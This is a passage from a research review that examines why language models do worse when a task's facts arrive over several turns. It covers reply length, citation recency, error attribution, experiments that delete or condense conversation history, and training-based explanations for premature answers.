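A more serious problem is that the averages for later attempts cover a different mix of conversations. Only conversations that are still unsolved contribute a sixth or a tenth attempt, and only problems with many shards last that long. The longest programs in the Code results come from eleventh attempts, which a typical problem of three to five shards could never reach. Problems with eleven conditions probably need longer programs in any setting, so the curve would rise somewhat even if no conversation contained any bloat.

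A second comparison avoids part of this difficulty by considering only correct answers. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations and 668 in the full setting, a difference of 27 percent. Correct database queries averaged 129 and 113 characters, a difference of 14 percent. Models solve fewer problems in sharded conversations, and the ones they still solve are probably simpler, which should make the correct programs shorter. They are longer instead, which is fairly good evidence that conversation adds text to an answer.

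The extra length is weaker evidence that the added text does harm, since all of these answers were correct. The researchers take it as a hint of lower quality, but a longer program may just contain more comments or check its input more carefully. To show that the extra text comes from old assumptions, someone would have to compare the successive versions line by line.

On the summarising task, summaries also grow because models forget an instruction, which is a different failure from holding on to an earlier answer. The first message limits the summary to 300 words. Models largely kept to this limit when they received everything at once, but often exceeded it over several turns.

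### Longer replies and lower scores

The next analysis looks at the length of the whole reply, including explanations and questions. It is better designed than the timing analysis because it compares runs of the same model on the same problem. For each model and problem, the researchers ranked the ten conversations by average reply length and put two in each of five groups, so hard problems and models that write long replies are spread evenly across the groups.

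| Length of replies | Code | Math | Database | Actions | Data-to-text | Summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 55.3 | 62.9 | 43.8 | 41.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 40.7 |
| Short | 52.3 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Median | 48.9 | 62.1 | 37.3 | 54.2 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 40.1 |
| Long | 46.9 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 53.6 | 23.1 | 12.0 | 38.6 |
| Longest | 42.5 | 56.1 | 31.3 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 10.3 | 35.6 |

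On average, the conversations with the longest replies scored 5 points lower than those with the shortest. Scores hardly differed among the three groups with the shortest replies, and most of the drop came in the two groups with the longest. In the Actions task, however, the shortest replies scored worst. The paper doesn't explain why, but these problems require several commands at once, so a very short reply may have left one out.

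Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user has said. They think this also explains why the two reasoning models, whose replies were 33 percent longer on average, did no better than the others. This is plausible, but reply length is a crude measure of assumptions, and there are simpler explanations for most of the tasks.

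On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, success can lower a run's average reply length, rather than short replies causing success. Answers tend to grow as a conversation goes on, and a run that succeeds early ends before the longest ones. On Code in particular, reply length is also related to when the model answers, because a clarifying question is much shorter than a program. The runs with short replies are likely to be the ones where the model asked more questions and answered later.

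On the other two tasks, the scoring itself may penalise length. The researchers cut summaries of more than 300 words to that limit before grading, removing words from each bullet point in equal proportion. They did this to be fair to summaries within the limit, but the missing words alone may lower a shortened summary's score. In captions, extra words reduce the overlap with the human versions.

When the researchers compared runs of the same problem, the gap between the extreme groups was 5 points. In the timing analysis, which compared different problems, the gap was more than 33 points. The two analyses measure different behaviours, so the gaps need not be equal, but the larger timing gap is a reason to suspect that differences between problems enlarge the timing effect.

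### Which documents the summaries cite

The summarising task gives some evidence of which parts of a conversation a model uses, because each point in a summary must cite its source. The researchers randomly assigned two documents to each turn. After eight turns, a model that used the documents evenly would give each turn's pair roughly 12 percent of its citations.

| Turn in which the document arrived | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
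|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations in eighth-turn summaries | 13% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 20% |

The remaining 5 percent or so of citations refer to documents that do not exist. The models cite documents from the last turn two and a half times as often as those from the second or third. This imbalance develops gradually. In second-turn summaries, the two pairs of documents get almost equal shares of the citations, at 48 and 49 percent. By the third turn, the newest pair gets 38 percent and the pair before it gets 28 percent. The effect appears in all the models, though it is usually weaker in the more capable ones.

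Random assignment makes this the least confounded of the four analyses. The documents from the eighth turn are on average no more relevant than those from the third, so the difference must come from when they arrived. The effect on the quality of the summary is less certain, because each important point appears in three documents, and a model that cites a recent source for a point may have found it earlier in another.

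The result gives little support to anchoring. A model anchored to its first summary should keep citing the documents that summary covered. The first pair of documents is cited more than the second and third, but the newest documents are cited most. Laban and colleagues describe this as adjusting too much to the last turn, which is nearly the opposite of relying too much on earlier replies. Both could happen in one summary if the model kept its old wording and gave the latest documents too much space. The citation counts cannot confirm this, because they do not track which sentences survive from one version to the next.

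### Tracing wrong answers back to earlier replies

Lengths and citation counts are indirect signs of reuse. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the content of the replies. They use "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even when the user has supplied information that invalidates it. The paper mainly proposes a training method to counter this tendency, and the error analysis motivates it.

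The researchers studied two kinds of conversation. In one, as in the sharded setting, the user adds facts one at a time. In the other, the user starts with a complete problem in which some numbers are wrong, then corrects them turn by turn. The researchers scored only the final reply in each conversation.

One of their examples shows the mechanism more clearly than the pastry conversation does. A user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and explains that he went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. Before the user has given a price, the model supposes that insurance might cover 80 percent of the cost. The user then says that an hour costs $125. The model correctly calculates

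6 × 2 × 2 × $125 = $3,000,

but then applies its own invented insurance and gives John's cost as $600. The user never mentioned insurance. The final error comes directly from the earlier reply, and the rest of the calculation is right.

To find out how common such cases are, Chen and colleagues collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and asked GPT-4o to assign each failure to one of three categories:

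- Misleading context, where the earlier replies look correct but create a misleading or contradictory background for the facts that follow.
- Propagated error, where an earlier reply is plainly wrong and the model carries the mistake into its final answer.
- Local reasoning failure, where the earlier replies are generally good and the model goes wrong only in the last turn, for example through an arithmetic slip or by losing track of the question.

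GPT-4o put 70 to 90 percent of the failures into the first two categories, which both cover failures attributed to earlier replies. In further tests with GPT-5-mini and o3, the share was again above 70 percent.

The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the reasoning in the final reply with the reasoning in the reply before it, rating their similarity from 1 (a completely fresh approach) to 5 (nearly identical). Most conversations received a 4 or 5, and the ratings had almost the same distribution whether the final answer was right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings showed the same pattern.

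Chen and colleagues conclude that models reuse earlier reasoning whether it is good or bad. The ratings are consistent with that, but they also show that reuse alone does not distinguish failure from success. The rating scale counts a reply as strongly similar if it keeps the same logic and changes only the numbers, which is often the right way to respond to a corrected number. In the second kind of conversation, the user corrects only numbers, so a good final reply should closely resemble the previous one. Any harm must therefore come from what the model reuses, and the argument for that depends entirely on how GPT-4o sorted the errors.

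### How far to trust the judge

The paper includes the instructions GPT-4o received for rating similarity, but not those for assigning blame. It reports no human check of the blame labels, and Gemini repeated only the similarity ratings. The 70 to 90 percent figure therefore depends on one model's unverified judgement.

The categories also make it easy to blame earlier replies. When facts arrive one at a time, almost any early answer is wrong or incomplete when judged against the full problem. Suppose the model in the snowball conversation first replied 3 hours and later made a simple mistake dividing 60 by 12. GPT-4o could reasonably call the failure local, but it could also point to the 3-hour answer and call the context misleading. In the conversations with corrected numbers, the first reply is nearly always wrong because it answers a problem that contains false figures.

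The researchers compared failed and successful conversations for similarity and found no difference, but they didn't compare them for errors. If GPT-4o also found misleading or mistaken replies in 80 percent of the successful conversations, finding them in 80 percent of the failures would mean very little.

Their selection of cases also affects the figure. They kept only problems that the model solved more than 70 percent of the time when it had all the information in one message. This sensibly removes problems that are beyond the model in any setting, but it also removes many of the failures that GPT-4o would have classed as local, so the result does not describe all errors in multi-turn conversations.

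The paper's own scores allow a rough check. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct solved 78.2 percent of the math problems in one message and 44.3 percent over several turns, so its failure rate rose from 21.8 to 55.7 percent. If the conversation only added new failures to the existing ones, it caused 33.9 of the 55.7 percentage points, or about 61 percent of the failures. Leaving out the problems that the model finds hard in a single message would raise that share, so a figure of 70 percent or more could be right. But this calculation doesn't separate mistakes carried over from earlier replies from other effects of the conversation, such as trouble combining scattered facts.

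Repeated tries also don't show where the errors come from. Chen and colleagues found that when a model was given the facts one at a time, its chance of solving a problem in a single try fell by more than 20 percent on average, while its chance of solving it at least once in eight tries fell by less than 7 percent. They infer that the conversation history leads the model away from a solution it can still find. That may be true, but random errors in the last turn would also leave some of the eight tries correct.

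Other research suggests that language models have difficulty locating the source of a failure. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) studies a guessing game in which the assistant asks questions to identify a hidden object and sometimes misinterprets an answer. When the misinterpretations arose naturally, the researchers had no record of where they occurred. They preferred to measure how many further exchanges the assistant needed to recover after checking the suspected mistakes, rather than rely mainly on a model's labels, which depend on that model's accuracy as a judge.

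By that measure, Llama 3.1-8B was poor at diagnosing its own failed games. Finding the mistakes with a separate statistical method reduced the cost of recovery by 41 percent on average compared with using the model's own diagnosis. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misunderstanding that spoiled the game may also distort the diagnosis. GPT-4o's error rate can't be inferred from this result, because GPT-4o is a stronger model and was judging GPT-5-mini and o3, not itself. But the result shows why a plausible account of where a conversation went wrong needs testing.

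The direct test of whether a model's earlier replies cause failure is to change them and see whether the final answer improves. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced these replies with the word "Acknowledged". About half of the failed conversations on right-or-wrong tasks then ended in a correct answer, though some might have done so if rerun with the replies unchanged.

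## Experiments that remove, restate or repair the conversation history

Researchers test whether a model's earlier replies cause its later failures by changing the conversation history it receives, keeping the user's facts the same, and comparing the final answers. Some restate the facts, some delete or replace the model's replies, and some try to repair the exchange that went wrong.

### Restating the facts

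Laban and colleagues ran two tests that repeat the user's facts but leave the model's replies in place. In the "recap" setting, the user completes an ordinary sharded conversation, then sends one more message that says the model's earlier solutions were wrong, lists all the shards and asks it to try again. In the "snowball" setting, each user message repeats the earlier shards and adds a new one, so the last message contains all of them.

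The table gives GPT-4o's average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Setting | What the last message contains | What comes before it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction | Nothing | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the shards | Nothing | 90.9 |
| Recap | All the shards, and a statement that earlier answers were wrong | A complete sharded conversation | 76.6 |
| Snowball | All the shards | A conversation that repeats the facts every turn | 65.3 |
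| Sharded | The newest shard | An ordinary sharded conversation | 59.1 |

Dividing each test's gain over the sharded score by the gap between full and sharded gives the share of the loss that it recovered:

- recap: (76.6 − 59.1) / (93.0 − 59.1) = 52 percent
- snowball: (65.3 − 59.1) / (93.0 − 59.1) = 18 percent

The paper reports a 15 to 20 percent improvement from snowball. GPT-4o's result fits that range if the figure means the share of lost points that was recovered. The model's score rose by only about 10 percent.

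GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower in the recap setting than in the concatenated setting, although both end with a message that lists every fact. This gap understates the difference, because a conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so only failed conversations should reach the recap message. GPT-4o failed in 40.9 percent of sharded conversations, and the recap raised its score by 17.5 points, so it corrected about 43 percent of those failures. When the same list arrives in a fresh message, GPT-4o fails only 9.1 percent of the time. Even if all of those failures were on problems it had also failed in sharded conversations, GPT-4o would still solve 78 percent of those problems (31.8 of 40.9 points) from a fresh message.

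The old transcript therefore seems to hurt GPT-4o's performance considerably even when the model no longer has to gather the facts. But the transcript includes the user's earlier messages as well as the model's replies, so each fact appears twice in slightly different words. Also, only the recap tells the model that it was wrong, which could help by ruling out the old answer or hurt by making the model change correct work. The 14.3 points combine the effects of the model's earlier replies, the repeated facts and being told of the error.

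The snowball result is evidence against the rival explanation that GPT-4o's main problem is combining facts from several messages. If it were, a last message containing every fact should have removed most of the loss, but it removed less than a fifth. The recap did much better with the same facts. It gave the model an extra attempt, which would fix some failures by chance, and it rejected the earlier answers outright. That rejection would help an anchored model, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the extra attempt.

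### Deleting the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept all the user's messages but replaced each of the model's past replies with a short placeholder. On 103 sharded math problems from the original study, this recovered part of the accuracy that models lose in conversation. The facts were still spread over several messages, so the improvement did not come from gathering them in one place.

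One of their examples follows an invented detail through a whole conversation. John has an 80-foot tree, can use 80 percent of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, gets 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. He makes

80 × 0.8 / 4 × 5 × $1.20 = $96.

When the user had given only a tree's height, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. Every later reply built on that number, giving 35.4 usable cubic feet, then 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and finally $97.80. With its past replies removed, the model answered $96.

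The invented diameter cancels out when the model divides the usable volume by the volume of one log, so correct arithmetic would still have given exactly 16 logs. But the guess added an unnecessary calculation, and the model made a mistake in it. The volume should have been 43.6 cubic feet, and the model carried the error through four more turns.

An earlier reply can also lead to an error when the model doesn't copy it. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, had to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party that ended with 10 quarts left. The user said that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, and the model correctly answered 16 quarts. The user then mentioned 16 students who drank 2 quarts each. GPT-5.2 added 32 and 10 to get 42 quarts, leaving out the 6 quarts that the first group drank. With its past replies removed, it counted both groups and reached the correct answer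 of 48 quarts. This is nearly the opposite of anchoring, because the model discarded a total that it should have added to.

Huang and colleagues chose their examples from conversations where the model replied much better without the history, so the examples show how earlier replies do harm but not how often this happens.

Deletion works less well in real chats. The researchers took conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chat logs, and had four models write the next reply from different versions of the history. GPT-5 judged each reply against one written with the full history. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well or better with the reduced history.

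| What the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each past reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the most recent exchange and the current message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with no past replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Deleting the model's past replies does the most harm when the user's message refers to one of them. In one conversation, the user asks for references to support a text and later complains, "The second one is not working." A model that can't see its list of references can't identify which one the user means. GPT-5 classified 36 percent of user messages after the first as self-contained requests and the rest as follow-ups to something earlier. On follow-ups, the version without past replies won only about 40 percent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30 percent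 for GPT-5.2.

Two features of this test may make deletion look worse than it is. The past replies came from the logs, so the models were mostly reading another model's words. When the researchers repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history, deletion often did about as well as keeping everything. The judge also read the full transcript and may have favoured replies that matched the transcript. When GPT-5 saw only the user's messages, deletion again did better.

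Deleting the model's earlier replies suits the sharded problems unusually well because the user's messages contain every necessary fact. In ordinary chats, however, the user often wants to change an earlier reply. The success of one-sentence summaries suggests summarizing earlier replies as a compromise. In one programming chat, a model with the full history reused a long piece of old code when the user had asked for a different function. With only a summary of its earlier work, it wrote the new function.

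The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the past replies. With the classifier deciding, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as with the full history on 92 percent of turns and used 38 percent fewer tokens. The classifier was not very good at predicting which version the judge would prefer, so this result is probably due largely to the many turns where keeping or removing the past replies makes no difference.

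### Replacing replies in five models

Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using all six of the original tasks and five models. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, are much newer than any in the original study. They ran everything at temperature 0 and scored only the final reply, from 0 to 1. Every model scored lower in the sharded setting than in the full one, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

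They then took each finished conversation, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, closing only about 15 percent of the average gap of 0.186.

Replacement lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.149 and raised the scores of the other four models. The overall average gain of 0.027 implies that those four gained about 0.071 on average. Their average gap was 0.180, so they recovered about 40 percent of their loss.

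Results varied just as much between tasks. On Actions, where the model writes commands for software tools, the average gain was 0.223, and all five models improved. On Code, the average score fell by 0.133, and four of the five models got worse. Database scores hardly changed on average, even though that task had some of the largest losses in conversation. Replacing the models' old queries usually doesn't fix their failures on multi-turn database tasks.

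On the four tasks scored as right or wrong, replacement turned 303 of the 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of the 1,329 successful ones into failures. Because these losses offset much of the gain, the success rate rose only from 69 to 75 percent.

Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" could hurt its performance in several ways, all of which would make the harm from those replies look smaller than it is. A program from an earlier turn may be nearly right, and without it, the model has to start again, which could explain the losses on Code. The user's messages may also depend on what the model wrote. If the model asks whether Jay wants 60 snowballs and the user says yes, replacing the question removes the number from the conversation. A model whose previous replies are all "Acknowledged" might also continue that pattern instead of solving the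 problem.

Replacing the replies with a placeholder shortens the transcript, so on 264 conversations the researchers also repeated the placeholder until it had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long placeholder and 0.069 with the short one, so the shorter transcript doesn't explain it.

As the other control, the researchers tested whether a lucky second try could explain the gain. For 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, they regenerated the last reply twice, once with the history unchanged and once with the earlier replies replaced. The score was 0.358 higher with the replacements. A gain this large isn't typical, because they had chosen conversations where the model had done worse than in the full setting, but it is clearly more than a second try alone achieves.

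### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which replies make the model do worse. In a procedure they call "Turn Surgery", they replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", resent the user's remaining messages, and let the model write a new reply to each. They did this for every reply except the last in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than in the full setting, which gave 1,440 usable results.

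On average, 32 percent of the replacements in a conversation improved the final score, 58 percent made no difference and 11 percent lowered it. In 64 percent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the score. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 48 percent of the failed conversations had at least one reply whose replacement led to a correct answer.

The last two figures are easy to overrate because some attempts would have succeeded by luck. Each conversation got about six attempts, one per reply, and every attempt also let the model rewrite everything that followed. When the researchers compared 219 replacements in Qwen3-14B's conversations with reruns that left the reply unchanged, 57 did better, 35 did worse and 127 did the same. The average gain over these reruns was 0.085, while the average gain over the original scores was 0.148 for the whole set. Even at temperature 0,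 only 43 of 60 selected replacements had the same kind of effect in three runs.

If premature answers are the main source of harm, replacing the earliest replies should help most. The results support this only weakly, with a correlation of −0.14 between a reply's relative position and the benefit of replacing it. An early replacement also lets the model rewrite more of the conversation, which could by itself produce a correlation this small. In 100 of the 151 conversations where replacing a reply helped, this was true of more than one reply, so failures usually don't depend on a single turn. The researchers also looked for matching changes inside Qwen3-14B and found no single pattern that held across tasks.

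### Locating and repairing a misunderstanding

Replacing replies one by one can show which ones mattered, but only after someone has checked the final answers. A chatbot that has just given a wrong answer needs to find the mistake without knowing the right answer. Morosini and colleagues built a method for this called Loci, which treats a conversation as a series of facts the assistant has recorded about what the user wants.

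Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." by mistake. It now rules out the flight the user wants, and every suggestion will be wrong. When the user rejects a suggestion, Loci goes through the flights that remain and asks of each one which records would have to be wrong if this were the right flight. It gives more weight to flights that require fewer mistakes. A record's score is the total weight of the flights that it rules out:

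cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every candidate x that record i excludes,

where b(x) is the estimated probability that x is what the user wants.

In an invented example of the calculation, the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "nonstop" and "under $300", and each record has a 90 percent chance of being right. Three flights remain, all equally likely at the start. For simplicity, each record multiplies a flight's weight by 0.9 if the flight fits it and by 0.1 if the flight conflicts with it.

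| Flight | Records it conflicts with | Weight | b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before 6 p.m. | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.82 |
| B | Nonstop, under $300 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.09 |
| C | Before 6 p.m., nonstop | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.09 |

Flights A and C conflict with the departure time, so the departure-time record scores 0.91. "Nonstop" scores 0.18 and "under $300" scores 0.09. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because more than one record can be wrong. Loci then deletes the highest-scoring record if its score is very high, asks the user to confirm it if the score is moderate, and otherwise continues without changing the records.

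The researchers tested Loci mainly on their guessing game about a hidden object. When they planted errors, at the highest error rate, the item Loci ranked as most likely to be an error was a real one 74 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the best alternative. In free conversations, where Llama 3.1-8B made its own mistakes, recovering from a wrong guess took 46 to 79 percent fewer exchanges with Loci than with the best alternative, depending on the category of object. Across the four categories, recovery with Loci took an average of 8 exchanges, compared with 42 for starting over.

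This is good evidence that some failures come from a few faulty interpretations and can be fixed by correcting those interpretations. But the method needs a complete list of things the user might want, which exists for flights or a guessing game but not for most programs or essays. It also assumes that users never change their minds and always confirm or reject a record correctly. The comparison with starting again doesn't apply directly to sharded tasks, because restarting the game discards every answer the user has given, while someone with a sharded task can put all the facts in the first message of a new chat.

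### Resetting and condensing the history automatically

The simplest thing a developer could try is warning the model. Laban and colleagues added a note to the system prompt saying that the conversation would probably have several turns and that details would be missing at first. Scores rose by about 1 percent. Other methods change the conversation history.

ERGO ("entropy-guided resetting for generation optimization"), a method that Haziq Mohammad Khalid and colleagues published in 2025, treats a rise in the model's uncertainty as a sign that the conversation is going wrong. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model gives one next token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. When entropy rises, ERGO rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt, leaves out the model's past replies, and has the model answer from there. This amounts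 to switching from the sharded setting to the concatenated one partway through the conversation.

According to Huang and colleagues, ERGO can outperform the full history on multi-turn math and coding, but its authors tested it only on synthetic conversations. ERGO both gathers the facts and removes the replies, so its success doesn't show which remedy matters more. Its trigger is a rise in the model's uncertainty, so it may miss confident errors, which might include the answer that Jay needs 3 hours.

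Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, took a more gradual approach. These researchers at Oracle object that a recap requires knowing in advance which turn is the last, and that repeating every request can lead a model to answer old questions again. Their system condenses the history in the background:

1. After four turns, a second model (Llama 3.3-70B) rewrites the four exchanges as one short exchange. It follows worked examples of what to keep word for word, what to merge and what to drop.
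2. The fifth turn proceeds with the original history, so the user doesn't have to wait.
3. From the sixth turn, the chat model sees the condensed exchange followed by the fifth turn in full.
4. When enough new turns have accumulated, the system condenses them together with the earlier condensed exchange.

A simple rule skips condensing when the conversation contains a lot of user text and the replies share many words, because condensing could then lose something important. For the tasks that Singh and colleagues scored for accuracy, the table compares scores and the average amount of history in the model's input.

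| Task | Score, full history → condensed | Tokens of history, full → condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.1 → 86.8 | 165 → 124 |
| Math | 83.5 → 84.8 | 1,260 → 354 |
| Code | 74.7 → 77.3 | 539 → 272 |
| Database | 77.0 → 79.4 | 105 → 104 |
| Recalling earlier instructions | 94.2 → 92.2 | 1,258 → 562 |

The MT-OSC abstract states that the method "consistently narrows" the gap in scores between tasks given in one message and tasks given over several, but the change in scores over all ten datasets was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). On the Database task, the system condensed almost nothing and the score still rose by 2.5 points, which must be mostly chance. The gains on Math and Code are about the same size, so they should be read with caution. The method does save tokens, up to 72 percent in ten-turn conversations. MT-OSC is better evidence that models can do without most of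 the transcript than that the transcript makes them fail.

Condensing may help so little because it preserves some of the earlier errors. The second model selects what to keep before the user has finished explaining, and it summarises the replies along with the facts. An invented assumption that looks important at that point may survive in the condensed version.

### Starting a new chat

Laban and colleagues advise users to try again in a new conversation if there is time, since the same information often leads to a better result on another run. They also recommend gathering all the requirements into one message before retrying. A user who doesn't want to do this by hand can ask the model to combine everything they have said into a single instruction and paste that into a new chat.

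The concatenated setting is the main evidence for the second piece of advice, because its single message is much like the one a careful user would paste. The researchers don't report testing combined messages that people or models wrote after a conversation had failed, so the real benefit depends on how faithful the message is. A model asked to summarise the pastry conversation might list its own chocolate croissant among the user's requirements. It is safer to ask for only the user's statements and to check the result before pasting it.

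Some users try restarting the conversation themselves. Huang and colleagues describe a WildChat conversation in which a user asks GPT-4 to fix a program that should keep a population of 10 individuals. The first repair leaves 2, the second leaves 8, and the third leaves 2 again. The user then asks for a text to paste into a new conversation, including the code. This would remove the failed explanations but carry over the broken program. Describing what the program should do, and including only the last version that worked, would give the model a cleaner start.

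Laban and colleagues call these strategies cumbersome and argue that developers should make models reliable enough not to need them. Later researchers have tried to train models to be that reliable. For now, restarting has an advantage over the automatic methods because users know which facts they supplied.

### How much of the drop earlier replies cause

Restating the facts or deleting the replies recovers part of the loss, and doing both recovers nearly all of it. For GPT-4o, restating the facts but keeping the transcript recovered 18 percent of the loss with snowball and 52 percent with recap, while putting the facts in a fresh message recovered 94 percent. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, removing the replies but leaving the facts scattered recovered about 15 percent across five models, or 40 percent across the four that benefited. These percentages can't be added together because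 they come from different models, tasks and scoring rules. They suggest, however, that scattered facts and earlier replies make each other's effects worse, perhaps because a model that has to search several messages for the facts is more likely to rely on an answer it has already worked out.

Removing earlier replies probably recovers between a seventh and two-fifths of the drop, with large differences between models and tasks. The replies probably do more harm than this range suggests, because removing them also discards useful work. Removing replies only where that helps would raise the success rate on right-or-wrong tasks by at most 16 points. This figure counts all of the 303 rescued conversations, some of which would have succeeded on any second try.

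The evidence that premature answers cause later failures is weaker. These experiments removed every kind of reply, including clarifying questions and general discussion, so they show that a model's earlier replies can cause later failures, but not that the harm comes from answering too soon. Replacing only the answer attempts would test that directly.

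## Theoretical explanations of why models answer too early

A model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse, but this does not explain why it first guesses instead of asking for missing information. One explanation is that training rewards immediate answers. Another is that users' messages are too ambiguous for any model to interpret reliably. Neither fully explains why a model keeps a wrong guess after the user supplies the missing facts. That may have more to do with how the model treats its own earlier replies.

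### Rating one reply at a time

Developers usually finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) suspected that this procedure teaches models to guess.

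Suppose a user asks for a film to watch tonight. One reply lists five films, and another asks who will be watching. A rater who sees only these two replies can see what the list offers but not the benefit of the question, which would appear in the next reply.

Herlihy and colleagues express this as a difference between two goals. If θ is what the user really wants, q the request and a the model's reply, then:

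- a good chatbot maximises the expected value of U(θ, whole conversation)
- RLHF maximises the expected value of U(θ, q, a), which covers one reply

The same reply serves both goals when the request is complete. When it isn't, a clarifying question has little value under the second goal, however much it would improve the conversation. Raters must also guess what the user wanted, and they may like long, detailed replies more than users do.

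The researchers had a language model check 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for missing information. More than 23 percent lacked an important fact; one, for example, asked for places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 asked clarifying questions and hedged somewhat more often when more was missing, but it still usually answered directly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reported that models typically answer more than 95 percent of questions, including ambiguous ones.

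Herlihy and colleagues then simulated users who wanted films that met up to four requirements, and scored GPT-4 by the share of requirements its suggestions met. Opening with a question scored zero in the first turn but led to much better suggestions in the second, especially when the user had stated only one requirement or none.

Two proposed remedies need no retraining. The first is a prompt that instructs the model to ask about important factors only if the user hasn't mentioned them. For each new request, the second finds the five most similar requests from past conversations, checks which type of reply led to the best results, and instructs the model to reply that way. Both improved the suggestions for incomplete requests, the second slightly more.

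In the sharded setting, by contrast, warning the model that details would be missing barely helped. This may be because a sharded user supplies the next fact whatever the model does, whereas the film users revealed a requirement only if the model asked, and the conversation ended as soon as it made a suggestion. The film experiment shows that a model loses the chance to learn more when it guesses, but it can't show anchoring, because the model never has to revise its guess.

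### Whether preference training reduces questions

Herlihy and colleagues call their account of training a conjecture, and they did not compare models before and after RLHF. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing it in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They had models write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's messages in existing human conversations, then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. The models' messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain any of these.

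The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to find out which part of training was responsible, and tested it at ten points in each of two stages. During supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example replies, its agreement with humans about when to ask for clarification showed no trend. During preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the better-rated of two replies, agreement fell as training went on (correlation −0.78). This fall is consistent with the ratings, since 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones.

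Those ratings came from a synthetic dataset, so they don't show what human raters like. However, Shaikh and colleagues also examined models trained on human feedback and found that preference training reduced the three behaviours by an average of 7 or 12 percent, depending on the method.

The raw counts for Mistral are less convincing. Clarification requests made up 0.47 percent of its messages after fine-tuning and 0.93 percent after preference optimisation, a difference within the margin of error. The rate for human supporters was 3.05 percent. At rates this low, the agreement figure depends on a few messages. Requests were also rare before preference optimisation began, so ratings can't be the only cause. The example replies may be another, because only about 12 percent of the fine-tuning samples contained any question from the assistant.

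If short-sighted ratings are part of the problem, raters should see what a clarifying question leads to before they judge it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a scheme in which raters answer each question and judge it by the final answer that results. A question ranks above a direct answer only if it leads to a better final answer.

### When guessing is better than asking

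An early answer isn't always a mistake. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the ambiguity explanation, call answering early a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful. A small example with invented numbers shows when they are right.

Suppose one fact is missing and the model can either guess it or ask for it. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the guess is right
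- c, the cost of a question to the user
- w, the cost to the user of reading and correcting a wrong answer
- r, the chance that a wrong guess persists and spoils the final answer
- L, the cost of a wrong final answer

If asking always leads to the right answer, it costs c. A right guess costs nothing, and a wrong one costs w + rL on average. Guessing is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × (w + rL) < c, which means p > 1 − c / (w + rL).

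The table uses c = 1, w = 2 and L = 20.

| Chance that a wrong guess persists (r) | Average cost of a wrong guess | Guess only if p is above | Expected cost of guessing when p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 4 | 75% | 0.8 |
| 40% | 10 | 90% | 2.0 |

A guess with an 80 percent chance of being right has a lower expected loss than a question in the first two rows and twice the expected loss in the last. The guess is equally likely to be right in all three rows, but anchoring increases the loss when it is wrong. A model that tends to keep its errors should therefore ask more often than one that drops them easily.

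In the first turn of the snowball conversation, p is close to zero and guessing is the worse choice in every row. By the fourth turn, the answer of 3 hours might have an 80 percent chance of being right, and whether the model should give it depends on how easily it could abandon that answer later.

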